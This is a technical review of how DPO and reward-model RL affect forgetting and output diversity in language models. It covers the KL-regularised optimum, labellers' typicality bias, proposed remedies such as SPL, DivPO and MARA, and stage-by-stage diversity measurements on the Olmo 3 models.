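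RL doesn't always preserve old abilities over a long sequence of tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained vision-language models on five datasets in succession. Training with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's average on general benchmarks from 59.5% to 50.9%. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts made new tasks harder to learn and didn't reliably improve the final results. The paper's method, which limits drift in behaviour on earlier tasks, reached 64.3%. A model can evidently stay near its starting point on the prompts it is training on and still move away from it on others.

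### The DPO loss with new data

Swamy and colleagues isolated the effect of the data source by keeping the DPO loss and changing only the preference pairs, using Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts. Offline DPO used the original human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on those same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same settings and number of updates.

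With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO clearly won, and its lead in win rate stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels. The term "online" is slightly loose here, because the researchers sampled all of a round's responses before training instead of generating new ones at every step.

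The result is puzzling because all the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the original pairs, so its labels on new summaries can't add any. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training with the IPO loss and concluded that on-policy sampling matters in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how redundant labels could help.

They also doubt that better regularisation towards the reference model is the main explanation, though they accept that it contributes. Adding a reverse-KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, doesn't fully close the gap with online methods. SimPO performs well on several benchmarks with no reference model at all. Online training also does better on some tasks where staying near the reference has little value. Their online and offline runs used the same regulariser and still differed.

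The last argument is weaker than it looks because, although the formula was the same, DPO's reference term behaves differently on different data. Nguyen and colleagues showed that it acts much like a reverse-KL penalty only on pairs that resemble the policy's own outputs. One of Swamy and colleagues' tests also suggests that the match between data and policy matters. When the SFT model generated all the offline pairs and GPT-4o labelled them, a round of online DPO starting from the SFT model did no better than offline DPO. A further round, on samples from the DPO-trained model, still helped.

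Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to learn a fairly simple rule for recognising good summaries, and RL then searches for a policy that scores well under it. Offline DPO has to learn the writing policy directly from the pairs, which means searching a much larger set of possibilities. Both methods can represent the same policies, but the simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn.

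Several results fit this account. Reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, even when both used the same network and data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier.

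Swamy and colleagues then looked for cases where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point. When the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, online DPO gave no improvement. Predicting that score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it could write it out. These are good tests because the account predicted both results, but the first result also fits an explanation based on drift, since a two-word response has little room to drift.

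Tang and colleagues found that their offline policies were better than their online ones at telling which response in a fixed pair people preferred, yet wrote worse responses. Across their runs, accuracy at ranking pairs had little relation to the quality of the text, as Rafailov and colleagues also found.

Xu and colleagues tested repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples, known as iterative DPO. On the SafeRLHF data, the model wrote new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and the newly trained policy became the reference for the next round:

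| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

All of these runs started from the same SFT model. Training on new samples brought DPO up to PPO's level on safety but left it far behind on helpfulness. On Anthropic's dialogue data, iterative DPO scored 0.678 on a separate reward model, closing more than half the gap between offline DPO and PPO.

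Iterative DPO did much worse at programming, even though test cases provided almost perfect labels. On CodeContests, it solved 3.2% of problems, compared with zero for offline DPO and 15.2% for the SFT model. Its data for APPS were not fully on-policy. When the model failed to write any correct program for a problem, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so the hardest problems often had offline pairs.

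Because the reference changes after each round, drift from the original SFT model can build up, as it can with a moving reference in PPO. Xu and colleagues give no KL figures for these runs, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### What models forget after DPO

Most experiments on forgetting compare RL with SFT, and few measure DPO directly. One that does is by Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. They gave Mistral-7B a specific skill through SFT, using either HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, or a set of mathematics problems. They then trained it for one pass on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, which have little to do with either:

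| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

With DPO, the model lost about a tenth of its score on GSM8K and a quarter on MATH. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and is closer to the subject of the preference data, rose in both experiments. IPO also lowered the mathematics scores, despite its finite target gap.

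DPO on the same preference data did no such harm when the SFT stage had used the chosen dialogue responses instead. It raised the average over a broad set of benchmarks from 58.3% to 62.0%, and HellaSwag itself from 77.3% to 82.0%. In these runs, then, DPO damaged skills the model had just learned from unrelated data, but not every earlier ability.

Jiang and colleagues' method avoided most of the loss by continuing to train on the SFT data alongside the preferences. GSM8K rose to 67.1%, and MATH fell only to 16.0%. Some of this comes from extra training on the same data, which the researchers warn could lead to overfitting. Reward-model RL has needed a similar remedy. In the version of RLHF they describe, developers mix pretraining text into PPO training because scores on public language benchmarks otherwise fall.

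*CapTrack* (2026), which measures how post-training changes a wide range of abilities, is one of the few papers to directly compare forgetting under DPO and on-policy RL. In a preliminary test on legal data, GRPO lowered scores by about 4% on average relative to the original model, much the same as DPO. The main finding in favour of on-policy RL, that it causes less forgetting than SFT, therefore doesn't guarantee that it causes less than DPO.

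## Why the shared objective narrows a model's outputs

Preference training can make a model's answers less varied even if it works perfectly. The policy that scores highest on the shared objective often gives a much narrower range of answers than labellers' preferences span, and a small β narrows it further.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimous

Suppose labellers compare responses A and B, and a share p of them prefer A. Bradley-Terry turns that share into a reward gap of log[p/(1 − p)]. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so if the reference gives both responses the same probability, the odds of A against B become [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β). A's probability is then

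π*(A) = p^(1/β) / [p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β)]

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result for both RLHF and DPO. At β = 1, the policy chooses A as often as labellers do. But developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1, which raise the labellers' odds to the 100th or the 10th power:

| Labellers who prefer A | A's probability, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
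|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The same thing happens with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which four answers get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If each answer's reward is the logarithm of its share, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives the first answer 99.996% of the time.

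This narrowing can also hurt problem-solving. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but one hard problem can only be solved with coordinates. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses coordinates in 1.7% of attempts. It has a 24% chance of using them at least once in 16 attempts, whereas a policy that kept the 40% share would almost certainly do so.

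Whether amplification is harmful depends on why labellers disagree. If they have different tastes, the policy ignores a large minority. If some made mistakes, a policy that nearly always gives the majority's answer may be what everyone would want. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's dialogue data, and that much of this is probably noise. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the share of votes, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

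Slocum and colleagues also suggest that the optimum would produce one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if labellers had no strong preference between them. The table shows that this requires a slight preference and a very small β. If labellers split evenly, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between the two words.

### Reward gaps and the reference's imbalances

Dividing the optimum's probability for one response by its probability for another removes Z(x) and gives a more general formula:

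log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula to work out how diverse a perfectly trained policy would be. If two responses are equally likely under the reference, their relative odds under that policy depend only on the reward gap divided by β. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so a meaningless difference in scores could eliminate one of them.

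If two responses have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them at any β. In the earlier maths problem, lowering β removes the wrong answers, but algebra stays three times as common as trial and error. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution "multimodal" only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability. By that standard, a reference model that strongly favours one correct method is not multimodal to begin with, and the objective preserves the imbalance without making it worse.

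When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the first response has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0.75, but the reference model is 6.7 times as likely to produce the second. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. At β = 0.15, the second is favoured 56 to 44, and at β = 0.1 the first is favoured 65 to 35. At β = 0.01, the first is about 10 billion times as likely, so a developer who wants the model to produce both can't set β that low.

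*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

### The dispute over "mode-seeking"

A common explanation for the loss of diversity is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking". Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, gave this as the reason to try other divergences in DPO. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that reverse KL pushes a policy towards a single high-probability solution.

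If the exact solution to the shared objective is narrow, that is because the target distribution π* is narrow. As the derivation of the optimum showed, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*). A flexible enough model that fully minimises either reverse or forward KL reproduces the target, including all its peaks. The idea that reverse KL itself causes narrowing comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. When a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this happens only because a single bell curve can't match the target.

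They also worked out what happens if the penalty is forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). The optimum is then

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded responses still keep the reference's odds, so switching to forward KL doesn't remove that imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity depends mainly on the penalty's strength, the rewards and the reference, and much less on the direction of the KL.

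However, their own formula shows that the direction can matter a great deal when β is small. The next table applies both formulas to two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with 60% of labellers preferring A:

| β | B's probability, reverse-KL penalty | B's probability, forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.2% |

As β shrinks, the probability of the less popular response falls roughly in proportion to β with forward KL, but exponentially with reverse KL. So forward KL can preserve more variety even with perfect optimisation, when mode-seeking plays no part. Some of this difference comes from the scale of β, since reverse KL with β = 0.19 would also give B a probability of 10.8%.

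GX-Chen and colleagues establish that a narrow target is enough to explain narrow outputs, but they don't rule out mode-seeking in practice, where networks have limited capacity and training stops before reaching the optimum. The 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more cautiously worded, and describes the penalty's role as "more nuanced" than generic mode-seeking. Li and colleagues show that a different penalty can preserve variety in practice, but their method changes more than the divergence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mode-seeking either.

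### Labellers' taste for familiar text

The objective amplifies any differences in reward, and some of these may have little to do with quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, report that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer responses that a base model finds more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More preference data doesn't remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of annotators' preferences would include it.

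A simple model shows how the bias would affect both methods. Suppose labellers' reward for a response is its true quality plus ε times its log-probability under the reference. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + ε/β) × exp(quality/β)

If the labels had no bias, two equally good responses would keep the odds they had under the reference model. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent on the reference probability is 1.5, so odds of 3 to 1 become 5.2 to 1. At β = 0.01, the exponent is 6 and the odds become 729 to 1. DPO and reward-model RL fit the same labels, so the bias affects both methods.

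Replacing human labellers with a language model may not reduce the narrowing of outputs. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that model judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. This bias had looked like a preference for their own writing.

Typicality bias creates reward differences between equally good answers, and a small β magnifies them. The bias therefore complements explanations based on the algorithm, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an alternative to them.

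### When training misses the optimum

Training can make a model narrower than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the starting model's odds. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting only one of the numbers, at every penalty strength they plotted. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The optimum can't explain a run that settles on 2, because with equal rewards it still favours 1.

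Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how policies learn. If each outcome has its own adjustable score, the score rises at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its advantage. The more common of two equally good outcomes therefore gains faster and becomes even more common. This effect favoured algebra in the maths problem. Without a penalty, the share of answers using trial and error falls from 4% at 99% accuracy to 0.4% at 99.99%.

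Sinha and colleagues' theorem covers only an objective with reward alone, so it doesn't support their claim that this collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation. Even under that objective, the collapse slows as wrong answers disappear and the updates start to cancel out. With a KL penalty, the optimum still has algebra and trial and error at 3 to 1, and enough training should restore that ratio, but the penalty's effect is weak. At β = 0.01, when algebra makes up 95% of answers and trial and error 4%, the penalty favours trial and error by only about 0.02, while a right answer gets a reward 1 higher than a wrong one.

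Inverse probability scaling, a proposed remedy for this narrowing, divides each reward by how often its outcome appears among the samples for that prompt. In the idealised case, each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the scaled version covered all four. The method needs a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome, which is easy for positions on a grid but much harder for essays.

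DPO can also overshoot because its loss has no finite target when each pair has only one label. Training on fresh samples from the model can add to the overshoot through a feedback loop, because less varied responses become less varied training data. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to invent random characters and found that DPO reduced diversity more with fresh samples than with fixed ones.

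Training can also stop while the policy is still broader than the optimum. With a tiny β, the optimum is so narrow that training may never come close to it. Diversity then depends more on the number of updates and the learning rate than on β. This may help explain why Kirk and colleagues found less diversity per prompt with a stronger penalty, although the formula predicts more.

A model's outputs can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that the outputs of some models on some datasets are more varied than the text they should match, and that SFT can correct both too much and too little variety.

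### Separating entropy from the reference

Slocum and colleagues give separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, entropy and the responses' log-probability under the reference. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

E[r] + α H(π) + β E[log π_ref]

Both averages are over the policy's responses. Setting α = β recovers the ordinary objective. The optimum is now proportional to π_ref^(β/α) exp(r/α), and there is a matching version of the DPO loss:

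−log σ(α log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)])

With β = 0.1, a uniform reference and 60% support for the majority response, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that response's probability from 98% to 88%. At α = 1, its probability is exactly 60%, the same as its support.

SPL's optimum is DPO's optimum flattened by a "temperature" of α/β, applied to whole responses. Developers usually raise the temperature during sampling instead, which flattens each token choice separately, so odd tokens accumulate over a long text. SPL keeps the ranking of whole responses unchanged, but it also makes bad ones more likely. At α/β = 2, a response that was a million times less likely than another becomes only a thousand times less likely. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high settings, and that the best values of α lay between β and 1.

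An experiment on Mistral-7B compared SPL with DPO, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a raised temperature in all nine pairings of these measures, and beat every other sampling method tested in six. In mathematics, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, while SPL did best on hard ones when many attempts were allowed. On hard school mathematics problems, SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's success rate with 128.

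An outside test was less consistent. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, trained four models on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives average diversity, then the MT-Bench score for quality:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary objective | SPL | QEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 |
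| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 |

SPL increased diversity in three of the four models but reduced both diversity and quality in Llama-3.1-8B. QEMPO, Pan and colleagues' own method, is designed to find the highest-entropy policy that gets at least as much reward as the ordinary optimum, and its loss has no reference model. It produced higher diversity and quality than the ordinary objective in all four models. But if training reached QEMPO's exact optimum, every string with the same reward would be equally likely, so the method relies on a good reward model and limited training.

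### Using other divergences

Wang and colleagues' f-DPO replaces the log-ratio in DPO's implicit reward with the corresponding term for another divergence. For forward KL, the implicit reward becomes −β π_ref/π. This changes how far the policy must move to fit a label. If the chosen response's probability stays fixed and β = 0.1, DPO reaches 95% confidence in a label only when the rejected response is about six trillion times less likely than under the reference. With forward KL, it only needs to be about 30 times less likely.

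They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and sampled 25 responses per prompt. Accuracy is the share of preferences that the model predicts correctly, and distinct-2 is the distinct n-grams measure for pairs of words:

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
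| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most varied text, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between forward and reverse KL, barely reduced accuracy but added little diversity. In this test, changing the divergence mostly traded accuracy against diversity.

DPH-RL, an RL method from Li and colleagues, avoids some of that trade-off by applying the penalty to only some problems. Before training, it samples eight answers to each problem from the starting model. Problems with at least six correct answers (seven for Qwen models) are set aside as ones the model should keep solving. On these, training applies only a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, computed from the starting model's correct answers. On all other problems, the model trains on reward with no penalty.

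They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for a dataset called Bird, then also tested it on Spider, another set of database questions, and on mathematics:

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
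| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird itself, reverse KL preserved pass@16 as well as forward KL did, which mode-seeking alone doesn't explain. The advantage of DPH-RL was much larger on the other tasks, where practising problems the model could already solve may have helped as much as the choice of divergence. Runs with α-divergences, which lie between the two KLs, are a better test of the divergence's effect. With α-divergences closer to forward KL, pass@16 rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider.

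Applying the penalty to more problems preserved more variety but limited how much the model learned. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the penalty to every problem, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6%, above the starting model's score, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

### Changing the rewards or the pairs

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first finds the responses in a batch that score above a threshold. Among these, it picks the one that the reference finds most likely, z, as an anchor. Every other good response y then gets the reward

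r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

The added term cancels the reference's imbalance, so all the good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the maths problem with β = 0.1, trial and error would get a bonus of 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.11, and the optimum would use each method half the time. For free text, the bonus also tends to favour longer responses, because they have lower log-probabilities.

In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on general chat prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions. Average scores on a second reward model, not used in training, were 1.32 for GRPO, 1.45 for MARA with reverse KL and 1.60 for MARA with forward KL. GRPO produced an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.14 for MARA with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward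 KL. Only the forward-KL version's gain in distinct answers clearly exceeded the uncertainty. Embedding distance did not improve, and stayed below the starting model's under every method.

Lanchantin and colleagues change the preference pairs instead. Developers who build pairs from a model's own samples usually choose the highest-scoring response and reject the lowest-scoring one. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) chooses the rarest of the high-scoring responses and rejects the most common of the low-scoring ones, then trains with the ordinary DPO loss. Developers can measure rarity by the model's own probabilities, by word frequency or with a language model as judge. The pairs then favour responses that are unusual as well as good, which works against typicality bias.

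When Lanchantin and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random character, it used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. With fresh samples, DivPO made names, cities and occupations up to 30% more diverse on average than the original model's. They were also up to 46% more diverse than DPO's, and quality was higher than with DPO. When the task was to write five keywords for a story, DivPO raised diversity by up to 75% with similar win rates.

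DivPO still requires a preferred response in every pair, even when both responses are good. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead sets target odds between successful actions. By default, the target is the square root of the reference model's odds, so 3 to 1 becomes about 1.7 to 1. The method was tested on two sets of puzzle games and an online-shopping task. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with it solved more tasks, and found more distinct ways to solve them, than models trained on the same data with DPO or versions of DivPO.

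## Measured effects on output diversity

Under both methods, the exact optimum is often much narrower than the preferences behind it. Training rarely ends exactly at that optimum, so researchers must sample trained models to measure how much variety each stage removes. The most detailed measurements come from the open Olmo 3 models, because their developers released a copy after every stage. Few studies have compared the diversity of models trained with DPO and reward-model RL from the same SFT model, and their findings conflict.

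### The Olmo 3 models, stage by stage

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which reasons before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Each line had one version from after SFT, one from after DPO and one from after RL. The other six were RL-Zero models, which went straight from pretraining to RL.

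Each model generated 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries, code and mathematics to stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring diversity, so the results cover only the final answers. They used four measures: length-adjusted distinct n-grams, embedding distance, the Vendi Score, and a classifier that detects contradictions between pairs of responses.

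The table shows how much each stage changed the embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's figure, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

In SFT, the Think line learned from 2.3 million worked answers by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct data came from more sources, including three versions of GPT, and left out the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues link the Think line's larger loss of diversity to its narrow choice of teachers. But the Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think model rather than the base model. The Think model's diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base model's level, and Instruct SFT raised it to 62%.

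DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line and 4 points in the Think line. The Think line was less diverse before DPO, but it also lost a smaller share of its remaining diversity, about 11% compared with 37%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers have converged, the chosen and rejected responses both resemble its usual answer, so DPO's gradients are small. That would make sense if the model had written the pairs itself, but in the Olmo 3 recipe that Lambert describes, other models wrote them, so the model's own convergence would not make them alike. The pairs also differed between the lines, since the Instruct set added longer conversations and comparisons judged by GPT.

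On average, RL slightly raised diversity in one line and lowered it in the other, although both used the same method. Some effects on individual tasks were large. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, RL alone reduced the Instruct line's diversity by 37% of the base model's level, a larger drop than any other stage after SFT caused on any task.

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, but they improved little on at least one task, GSM8K. They solved 50% to 61% of its problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. A model whose behaviour has barely changed will keep most of its diversity. The amount kept also varied with the type of reward, from 99% of the base model's diversity when the reward checked whether the models had followed instructions to 88% when it came from running code.

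### Similar content in different words

The final models' outputs varied less in meaning than the base model's, but often more in wording. In story writing, the distinct n-grams score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in wording variety may be due to the base model repeating itself, as base models tend to do at low temperatures. All the models ran at a sampling temperature of 0.6, well below the 1.0 recommended for the base model. For the same reason, the table may understate how much diversity the other models lost.

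The stories improved in quality as they became less varied. By the Vendi Score, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, while the final Think and Instruct models' stories were about as varied as 2.6. A model judge preferred the later models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models' stories were as varied as the base model's but no better.

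The largest losses in the Think line came on questions where people hold different views or common misconceptions. Embedding distance fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, and by 79% on TruthfulQA. On PRISM, contradictions between answers still outnumbered agreements for the Think models, but not for the Instruct models. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a real range of opinions or incoherence.

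They also tested whether reasoning before answering made the answers alike. When they made the Think models answer immediately, accuracy fell, by as much as 32% on the programming test HumanEval, but diversity hardly changed, apart from small rises in stories and instruction-following. The models have therefore learned to give less varied answers, and users can't undo this by switching off the reasoning.

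### Fewer errors, or fewer kinds of right answer

Some of the fall in diversity is harmless because it comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, while the final Think model got about 15 right. The base model's wrong answers added to its measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore split the fall in diversity into two parts for six tasks with answers that a program can check. They measured the average embedding distance among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones.

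Suppose training lowers the first figure from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.20 to 0.10. Diversity has fallen by 0.20 overall and by 0.10 among correct answers. Half the loss is then genuine narrowing, and the other half comes from removing errors. The real shares varied widely:

| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 83% |
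| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

The second figure can be calculated only for prompts with at least two correct answers, so for a weak model it mostly covers the easier prompts. Text embeddings can also miss differences in how programs work. In a direct comparison of program structure, the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions were fairly similar to each other, so the last row may understate the narrowing.

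Narrowing matters when developers sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, voting this way over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24% and the final Think model's by 0.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the Think model without reasoning.

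Reduced diversity can also change which model does better over many attempts. On HumanEval, the final Think model solved 87.7% of problems with one attempt and 95.7% with 16. The Instruct model solved fewer with one attempt (81.2%) but more with 16 (98.2%).

### Why the Olmo 3 results don't rank DPO and RL

The Olmo 3 table can't be used to rank training methods by how much diversity they remove. SFT and DPO look harmful in it and RL nearly harmless, but DPO always came before RL, so RL started from models that had already lost most of their diversity. If the developers had run RL first, it might have removed some of the diversity that DPO removed.

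The lines also differed in their SFT data and preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues did not change the data while holding everything else fixed, so they say only that the timing of the diversity loss varies together with the data.

The RL stage also differed from reward-model RL in that it used checked answers as the reward and had no KL penalty, so the results don't show how a learned reward model affects diversity or whether a penalty protects it. Karouzos and colleagues list removing the penalty, "as in RL-Zero", among the changes that may be needed to raise a model's final level of diversity. But the Think and Instruct lines also had no penalty in their RL stage, and they ended at 38% and 34%. The difference was that RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO.

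Earlier training may also explain why some studies find only small losses in diversity. Pan and colleagues, for example, found little change under the ordinary objective, but their models had already gone through instruction tuning.

### Studies of one method at a time

Earlier researchers attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced it to the reward step in creative tasks, while others traced it to SFT in reasoning tasks and to DPO in story writing. The Olmo 3 results suggest that all of them could be right about the models they studied.

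The 2023 study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues is the best-known evidence that reward-model RL reduces diversity. It compared PPO with SFT and did not test DPO. In summarisation, PPO reduced diversity per prompt and across prompts, on measures of both wording and meaning. The loss across prompts is more surprising, because it means summaries of unrelated posts became more alike.

The closest counterpart for DPO is *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025), a study of stories. It used 53 writing prompts from Reddit, each with 50 stories that people had written before chatbots were common. Models then wrote 50 stories for each prompt. Each model-written story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human one, to keep the base models on task. These openings added some variety to every model's output, so they probably reduced the measured differences.

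In all five model families tested, the instruction-tuned version wrote less varied stories than the base version, and using the model's chat format usually reduced variety further. Its stories also covered less of the range of human stories, although more of them resembled something a person might have written. In OLMo and OLMo 2, the two families where the researchers could track variety through the stages of training, DPO reduced variety the most. As in Olmo 3, DPO followed SFT and the RL stage used checkable rewards, so this result doesn't show that DPO narrows a model more than reward-model RL would.

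Slocum and colleagues illustrate this narrowing by asking a DPO-trained Mistral-7B for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. In both stories they print, a Dr. Amelia cares for her ailing father. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 replaced the father with a sibling in both stories, but one doctor was still called Amelia, and that story broke down into fragments of computer code.

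### DPO and reward-model RL from the same start

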